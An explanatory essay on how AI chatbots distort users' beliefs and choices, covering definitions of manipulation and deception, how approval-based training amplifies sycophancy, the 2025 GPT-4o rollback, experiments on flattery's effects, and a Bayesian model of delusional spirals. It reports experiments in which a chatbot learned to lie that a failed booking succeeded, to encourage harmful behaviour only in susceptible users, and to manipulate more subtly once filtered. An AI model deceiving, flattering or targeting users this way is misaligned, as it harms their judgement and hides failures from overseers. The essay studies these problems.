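# How AI systems can distort people's behaviour and beliefs, and the case for legal limits

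## What it means for an AI system to distort behaviour or belief

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, draft letters, and get advice about purchases, illnesses, quarrels and moral choices. Most of these conversations do the user no harm, but some leave the user with a false belief or a judgement that is not really their own, or lead them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Philosophers, computer scientists and legislators use several overlapping terms for this, including "manipulation" and "deception", and define them differently. These differences matter in practice because the definition in a statute determines which products it covers. Fake images and videos made with AI to fool third parties raise separate problems, since their victims never talk to the system.

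### Five kinds of influence

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. A customer with £10,000 in an ordinary account asks the chatbot whether she should move the money into a five-year savings account, which the bank would like to sell her.

The chatbot could use rational persuasion. It would tell the customer the interest rate, the penalty for early withdrawal and the rate on her present account, and recommend the switch because she has mentioned she will not need the money for some years. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe this as offering people reasons they can think about and evaluate. The customer can check each reason and reject it.

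Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The customer's earlier questions suggest that she feels guilty about her children, so the chatbot writes that careful parents do not leave money idle and that most people her age have already switched. Both statements may be true, but the chatbot is using her guilt and the common habit of following the crowd to influence her, and it gives her almost no information with which to judge the account.

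El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any attempt to change what a person believes or does, whether by honest argument or manipulation, while Susser and colleagues use it only for honest argument. The broader definition suits chatbots better because one conversation can easily contain both honest argument and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body.

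Deception is the special case of manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that she can withdraw at any time when the contract forbids it. She may then reason correctly from a false premise. A true statement can also deceive. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who announces that some people may pay more tax, knowing that everyone will. A chatbot that mentions a fee for "some withdrawals" when the fee applies to all of them deceives in the same way.

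Coercion removes the customer's options without interfering with her reasoning. If the chatbot tells her that the bank will freeze her current account unless she opens the new one, she understands what is happening, and complying may be her only sensible choice.

Nudging changes the setting in which a person chooses. For example, a sign-up page might have a savings account already selected, which the person can deselect with a click. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, recommended defaults of this kind to get people to save for retirement. People have long disagreed about whether nudges are also manipulative. Susser and colleagues say it depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in people's decision-making or corrects one. By that standard, a default is probably acceptable if the page states it plainly, but probably not if it is a ticked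 box at the bottom of a long form.

### The trouble with defining manipulation

Manipulation is the hardest of the five to define. The philosopher Robert Noggle sorts most theories of it into three families in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). They treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each family faces difficult cases. Dressing well for a job interview influences people by non-rational means, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Nagging and emotional blackmail look manipulative but need not involve a trick, while pure misdirection involves no pressure.

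Susser and colleagues define manipulation more exactly, as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is visible. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing, and the buyers know why the house smells homely. A subscription service makes cancelling so tiresome that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, and the victim is then responsible for resisting. Susser and colleagues would call the visible cases failed attempts at concealment, but that seems a poor description of the subscription service, which never needed to conceal anything.

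Some writers join the criteria with an "or", so that meeting any one of them is enough. This covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what they have in common, and it produces all the false positives of each criterion. The working definition above also produces a false positive. When the customer accepts a correct interest rate from the bank without checking it, she does no conscious reasoning, but nobody has manipulated her.

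### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of manipulating someone, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the damage done when the influence succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Either can occur without the other. If the guilt trip moves the customer into an account that happens to suit her, she has suffered only process harm. If the chatbot persuades her with accurate reasons, but she loses her job two months later and has to pay the withdrawal penalty, she has suffered only outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that the same advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

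Noggle counts manipulation as a harm even when the person ends up better off, because people still object to manipulation for the target's own good. Suppose a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her resolve to stay away from an abusive partner. The friend may have acted rightly on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest way. Many philosophers trace the objection to autonomy, or to Kant's prohibition on treating people as mere means. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulation leaves the choice with the target and is common in benign parts of life, including courtship. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some other right. If Gibert is right, a legislator who bans manipulation as such ought to be able to name the right at stake.

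How broad a law must be depends on which of the two harms it targets. A statute against manipulative technique alone would cover the guilt trip even when the customer benefits from it, as well as much ordinary advertising, but it would let a regulator examine a chatbot's answers before anyone gets hurt. A statute that requires harm is much narrower, and someone has to prove that the harm occurred and that the chatbot caused it. A statute that required *only* harm would penalise honest advice that turned out badly, so legislators have reason to require both technique and harm, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

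El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on the process of manipulation. They argue that people agree about it more readily, that it is easier to study, and that manipulated people tend to make worse choices, so preventing manipulation also prevents much of the harm that results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 participants in which the frequency of a model's manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or actions. A change of mind in an experiment is not in itself a harm, but the finding weakens the case for using manipulative technique as a proxy for harm. A rule against manipulative techniques therefore has to be justified mainly by the wrong of manipulating people.

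### Distortion of reality, values and action

Another way to classify distortion is by its effect on the user, regardless of the method of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

In reality distortion, the interaction leads the person towards false beliefs about the world, other people or themselves. For example, the chatbot describes the site as degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. In value judgement distortion, the person has the facts right, but the system's view of right and wrong displaces their own. The chatbot might pressure someone who cares about the forest, perhaps without their noticing, to accept that economic needs should override it. Pressure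 in the opposite direction would count equally. In action distortion, the person's facts and values are both intact, but their action does not match them, often because they have handed the decision to the system. For example, someone short of time asks the chatbot to write a public comment on the plan and submits one that does not reflect what they think.

None of the three distortions requires manipulation. The misleading comment, for example, could be a drafting error. Not every change in a person counts as a distortion, either. Sharma and colleagues exclude the loss of skills that do not bear on seeing, judging or acting for oneself, such as a sailor forgetting how to steer by the stars after buying a GPS receiver. They count deference only where it results in one of the three distortions, since people reasonably defer to others all the time.

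Reality distortion is the easiest to check, because an investigator can look at the forest. Value judgement distortion is much harder to check. Sharma and colleagues define values as the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and they hold that people must discover these for themselves. But a good argument can also change someone's mind about jobs and trees. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who are rationally persuaded authentically endorse their new beliefs, which is one way to tell the cases apart. However, endorsement is difficult to judge from a transcript, and people who come to regret a change do so late.

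### How distortion enters without a plan

A chatbot can distort behaviour or belief without anyone intending it, because of how companies build chatbots. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly written by people. They then adjust the model with human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, and the developers train a second model (the preference model) to predict those ratings. They use its predictions as a reward to push the chatbot towards answers that people rate highly. Developers now also train on artificial examples that they generate from a written statement of how the model should behave, though human feedback remains central. Finally, the company that deploys the chatbot gives it standing instructions, which users usually do not see. A bank's instructions might list its products, set a friendly tone and name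 a goal, such as opening more savings accounts.

Distortion can arise at each stage. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that human text contains plenty of manipulation, and that a model trained to imitate this text learns to reproduce it. Distortion can also come from errors. Tarsney observes that when a model invents a slander about a real person, no human meant to deceive anyone.

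Feedback can make distortion more systematic by giving a system an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. To find incentives to influence people, they draw the training set-up as a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. If the bank trains its chatbot on completed sign-ups, one such path runs from an alarming sentence about inflation, through the customer's anxiety, to a new account. The system may still not learn the behaviour if the training is too short or there is too little data. It is more likely to learn it when it is trained to maximise reward over a longer period. For example, a video service that optimises for viewing time over many sessions can increase that time by starting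 people on a long series, which they then finish because they have already put in so many hours.

A deployer can produce the same effect without any AI expertise. Klenk describes software that shows visitors different versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may sell most because it tricks people, and the owner may never look at it closely.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

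Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, which makes it hard to call that web page manipulative, although it clearly would be if the owner had chosen the same design because it tricks people. One could accept this and use another word for the page. But the intention requirement faced problems even before AI. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others by aiming to get their way while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes the relatives who neglect her feel guilty by sending them extravagant gifts, without consciously meaning to. Small children also manipulate people, and few of them have elaborate intentions.

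Tarsney defines AI deception by its effect on people, without reference to the system's mental states. He argues that whether present systems have beliefs or intentions is controversial, and that a system that talks people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whether or not it has them. On his definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs on a question away from those they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to move their choices away from those they would endorse under the same conditions. He uses what people would endorse as the standard, rather than what is true or good for them, because he does not want to permit a chatbot to conceal a vaccine's side effects in order to lead people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

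Tarsney's account counts honest mistakes as deception. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, raises a different objection. Such definitions cover fairly simple and less dangerous forms of deception along with the strategic kind behind fears of large-scale harm, and they give little help to anyone searching a model's internals for signs of deceit. Berger proposes thinner versions of belief and desire, in which any internal state counts if it does the job of steering behaviour, so even a thermostat has them in a very limited form. The bank's chatbot would then deceive strategically if it represented the withdrawal ban correctly, was steered towards getting the customer to believe otherwise, and gave its answer because it represented that answer as leading her to the false belief. This fits the ordinary sense of deception, which is deliberate,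 better than Tarsney's account does. Tarsney's definition describes something closer to reality distortion, which may be the more useful category for protecting customers.

A related test requires no view about internal states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which a system intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one course over another. The test is to imagine that the outcome was guaranteed, so that the customer would believe she can withdraw at any time whatever the chatbot wrote. If an honest answer would then have served the system's goal equally well, the system gave the false answer in order to produce the false belief. If the chatbot had simply got the contract wrong, the guarantee would make no difference. The test is difficult to apply because, as Carroll and colleagues say of similar tests,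 one must know what the system is optimising and how it represents the world, which can seldom be observed in language models.

Klenk looks at why a system uses a given means of influence. He counts influence as manipulative when it aims at some effect and the means were not chosen in order to show people their reasons. This doesn't require malice, since indifference to those reasons is enough. The self-selecting web page qualifies, and so does a chatbot that the bank has tuned for sign-ups. To check for manipulation in practice, Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. He admits a serious risk that all generative AI might count as manipulative, which would make the word useless. The risk looks real for any chatbot trained to win approval, because the answers people approve of often differ from those that give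 them good reasons. Applying the test to particular answers rather than whole systems reduces this risk.

Courts can assign responsibility without seeing into a mind. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists places where a lawyer could find the missing intent: in the designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence law. Foreseeability covers much of the savings case, because a bank that rewards a chatbot for sign-ups can foresee that training will favour whatever produces them, including guilt and false urgency. An isolated error about the withdrawal rule, in one conversation among thousands, is harder to assign, and the argument would depend on how much checking the bank owed its customers.

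## How training for approval produces flattery, and what flattery does to judgement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user regardless of merit. Often a chatbot should agree, for example to confirm a true claim or respect a genuine preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the chatbot endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

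In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that they praised a poem or an argument more warmly if the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those assistants are long out of date, but human feedback training, which the researchers explored as a possible cause, is still the leading explanation.

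### From ratings to rewards

This explanation holds only if raters favour agreeable answers, the preference model scores those answers higher too, and training the chatbot on those scores changes what it writes.

The evidence that raters reward flattery is mixed. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They had a language model compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how well each feature predicted the crowdworker's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

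Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta re-examined that dataset and two others, and also checked whether the user had been right. In the Anthropic data, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. However, when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Some groups of raters therefore reward flattery on some subjects, but people in general do not seem to.

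One might expect such a weak preference to have a weak effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically why it need not. Developers usually fit a preference model's scores, r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a chatbot's usual behaviour. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false claim over one that corrects it 55% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the results to add up to one. This multiplies the odds that the chatbot agrees with the false claim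 by (55/45)^β. If it agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree about 40% of the time at β = 5 and about 65% at β = 10.

By the same formula, training has nothing to amplify if the chatbot never endorses the false claim to begin with, and it pushes the chatbot towards the truth if raters on the whole prefer the correction. To test whether agreeing or correcting answers score higher in practice, Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user stated or implied something false, generated 64 answers of each kind to every question, and scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the scores favoured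 agreement and fell on the others. This fits a 2023 result from Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimising against the preference model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking schemes for 20 attractive values, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on the judge's marks. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the schemes favoured these values and in 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The three-point gap is small, especially since the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce one.

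Training a chatbot to sound friendly can also make it more sycophantic, even if the training uses no ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had the chatbot's replies in real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They trained five models on these conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

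Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, or better, so warmth probably caused most of the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted this because friendly language in human text tends to go along with softened truths and a reluctance to contradict. Except for one of the smaller models, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could easily miss the change.

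### When users do the rating

Companies can also train on feedback from their own customers, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This feedback costs almost nothing to collect and tracks the satisfaction that brings people back, but training on it may produce more sycophancy than training on paid ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

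Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explored this danger with simulated users. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users treated the chatbot as a therapist, told it about temptations such as drug use or violence, and gave it good ratings for encouraging the behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do so.

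Most real users would not reward such encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to pick out those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The user descriptions that came with each conversation made the susceptible users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so they were easy to recognise. But the result held when the researchers left the gullibility out of the descriptions.

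The researchers' attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding conventional safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the manipulation became subtler. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests for sycophancy often found no difference between the manipulative models and the original, and never found one when only 2% of users were susceptible.

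These experiments used small models from 2024 and simulated users whom the researchers designed to be exploitable. They show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how many such users there are or whether any company's product has learned the same behaviour. They also give a reason to distrust averages, since a chatbot can behave well in almost every conversation and still do serious harm in a few.

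### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

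OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a longer account. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and it does not separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes, but it is consistent with the research on ratings.

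The account also explains how the update came to be released. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the results of its automated tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model because of problems with its behaviour even when trial users liked the model.

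The company came under pressure from users again that August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a model it had trained to flatter less. Many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Flattery does not explain the whole protest, since people had also grown used to the older model's tone and habits. But the two episodes show that companies have mixed commercial incentives, because obvious flattery embarrasses them while a milder version may keep their customers happy.

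### Eleven models and a Reddit forum

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the most thorough study of what flattery does to people. Earlier research had mostly looked at agreement with factual claims. Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy, where the chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

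The researchers first gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others three sets of material. The first was 3,027 everyday requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on who was in the wrong. In all of these posts, the vote had gone against the writer. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

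The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to mean percentage points. On the everyday requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. The models sided with the writers of the Reddit posts in 51% of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47%.

For the everyday requests and the harmful acts, the researchers counted only answers that clearly took a side. These were a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model on the everyday requests, and 1,432 out of 6,560 on the harmful acts. The 47% figure is therefore the share of harmful acts the models endorsed among those on which they gave a clear verdict, not among all those put to them. The human score on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts that the community had judged against the writer, though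 individual members may well have disagreed.

### What flattery did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, with their main analyses preregistered. In two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. Readers there had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it live with a chatbot over eight rounds. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

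Afterwards, everyone rated from one to seven how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between people given the flattering version and those given the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
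| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the average rating in the critical group. In the live chat, for example, conviction rose from a little over four to a little over five. The effects were smallest in this chat, where people knew the whole history of the quarrel and had a stake in it. Its results are probably the best guide to ordinary use.

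The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is how flattery makes people less willing to make amends, since people who think only about themselves have less reason to do so. The finding was exploratory but plausible, because a reply can leave out the other side of a quarrel without saying anything false.

When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone but kept the verdict the same, a warm, human-sounding tone did not significantly change either judgement. Making a flattering chatbot sound colder would therefore do little to help its users. This is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training for a warm tone can change the verdict itself.

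Labelling the advice as AI-made did not help either. Every reply in the labelling experiment came from an AI system, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants trusted the adviser more and rated the reply more highly, but flattery shifted participants' judgement of the quarrel by a similar amount whichever label they saw. Telling users that they are talking to a machine, known as AI disclosure, may therefore make them more sceptical of a chatbot without protecting them from its flattery. The experiment tested this only with a single written reply to an imagined quarrel. Flattery did have more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

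People also rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier, users tended to give higher ratings to those with signs of distortion. A company that selects models by customer satisfaction will therefore tend to select for flattery, even if nobody there wants it.

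### Objections to the study

The human baseline has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, accepted that the experiments show a causal effect. But Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter one another too (key passages quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Reducing sycophancy could also make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful.

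Cheng and colleagues (2026) agreed in their response that no single baseline is right for a system that people use as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They had chosen people with no stake in the quarrel because users often see a chatbot as that kind of outsider, and they got similar results when they used paid online workers in place of Reddit. They said that how a chatbot compares with a close friend is an open question. Their answer seems fair. A Reddit verdict reflects one community's norms and rests on one side's account, so it is weak evidence about who was at fault, though better evidence about what a disinterested stranger would say. Many people who consult a chatbot believe they are getting something like that stranger's opinion.

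The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The experiments therefore measured the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live chat, nobody established who had been right. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the flattering chatbot was correct and the critical one misled them. The imagined quarrels provide stronger evidence that flattery distorts judgement, because outsiders had at least agreed on a verdict.

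The researchers mostly measured intentions, and people who say they will apologise do not always do it. Their closest measure of behaviour was the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had encountered the critical version, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had encountered the flattering one. The difference is large, but writing a letter for an experiment is easier than facing the person.

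Each participant also had only one session, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect fades by the next morning or builds up over months as someone brings every argument with their partner to the same chatbot. The experiments did not cover delusional spirals, which are long exchanges in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user is nearly certain of it.

### Newer models

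The 11 models in the *Science* study included GPT-4o and the Llama-3 family, which developers have since replaced. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published measurements of 14 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree when it should not. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, with some of the Claude models close to zero. The results don't show how much the industry has improved, because the test differs from Cheng and colleagues'. They do show that a company can train a commercial chatbot that hardly ever agrees inappropriately with messages of this kind, and that other companies had not done so.

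The models also agreed inappropriately more often when a user's writing suggested that the user was closed to disagreement. On average, they did so with 34.2% of these messages, but with only 14% of those whose writer seemed open to disagreement.

Many chatbots now store information about their users, which can make them more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older model. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone cannot explain the rise. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect in everyday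 use is unknown. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

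## How repeated agreement can build a false conviction

The experiments on flattery lasted for a single reply or one short chat, but a delusional spiral can run to thousands of messages. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington used a mathematical model to test whether people who reason well can also be drawn in that far. The simulated user draws exactly the right conclusion from each new piece of evidence. In their simulations, a chatbot that often agreed with her could still make her almost certain of a falsehood.

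### A conversation in four steps

In the model, the user is unsure about a question with two possible answers. The researchers' example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulations they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
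2. The chatbot privately gathers two pieces of evidence.
3. The chatbot reports one piece to the user, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Each piece of evidence is either reassuring or alarming. If vaccines are safe, a piece has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If vaccines are dangerous, these chances are reversed.

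The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot flatters the user in a given round. When it flatters her, it reports whatever evidence would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.

The user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues count it as a catastrophic spiral if her confidence ever reaches 99%. The advertising trade publication PPC Land explains that this threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π.

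### Twelve replies from doubt to near-certainty

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. After each reply, the user multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by

P(reply if vaccines are dangerous) / P(reply if vaccines are safe).

A naive user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each alarming reply therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are unsafe by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each reassuring reply divides them by 1.5. The two cancel out, so only the surplus of alarming replies matters. If she starts at even odds, she needs a surplus of 12 to become 99% certain, which means odds of at least 99 to 1. Someone who began 90% sure that vaccines were safe would need a surplus of 17.

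An impartial chatbot rarely produces such a surplus. Only 40% of its replies are alarming, so the surplus falls by an average of one every five rounds, and the chance that it ever reaches 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

Flattery changes this because each reply depends on what the user has just said. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, she gets an alarming reply, which makes her slightly more likely to say it again and get another. At π = 1 the replies carry no information about vaccines, and the outcome depends on which opinions she happens to voice early on. Half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood.

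Invented evidence could mislead people even if it had nothing to do with their opinions, so the researchers simulated another chatbot that invented evidence just as often but at random. It also caused spirals, but at every rate of invention above zero it caused fewer than the flattering chatbot. The extra spirals must come from the match between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies, since nothing else differed.

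### Truthful chatbots and informed users

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They restricted the chatbot to true statements, as a developer might try to do by making it look up and cite sources. They also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her but not how often. The table shows how often catastrophic spirals occurred in each combination.

| | Chatbot that may invent evidence | Chatbot limited to true statements |
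|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Rises steeply with π, to 50% at π = 1 | Rises more slowly, but is above the impartial rate even at π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | No more than about 1.5%; above the impartial rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls | No more than about 1.5%; above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 upwards |

The 1.5% figure comes from the scale of the researchers' charts, which PPC Land reports. Both remedies help a great deal, and a warning helps more than accuracy.

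A truthful chatbot can still mislead by choosing which truth to report. If it has two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one is alarming 64% of the time (1 − 3/5 × 3/5). When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful flatterer can therefore support her that often, while an impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. When she says that they are safe, the flatterer can support her 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the impartial chatbot.

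At first these two effects cancel out. A user who is 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices each opinion equally often, so 40% of the replies she gets are alarming, the same share as with an impartial chatbot. But as she becomes more worried, she voices the false opinion more often. If the chatbot flatters her in every round, more than half of its replies are alarming once she is about 71% sure, which takes only three more alarming replies than reassuring ones. From then on, the chatbot's true statements are more likely to push her further into error than to bring her back. In the model, roughly 15% of naive users would end up in a catastrophic spiral this way.

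This tipping point exists only if π is above about 0.42. Below that, the evidence always pulls the user back towards the truth, but more weakly than with an impartial chatbot, so an unlucky run of alarming replies is more likely to push the user to the threshold.

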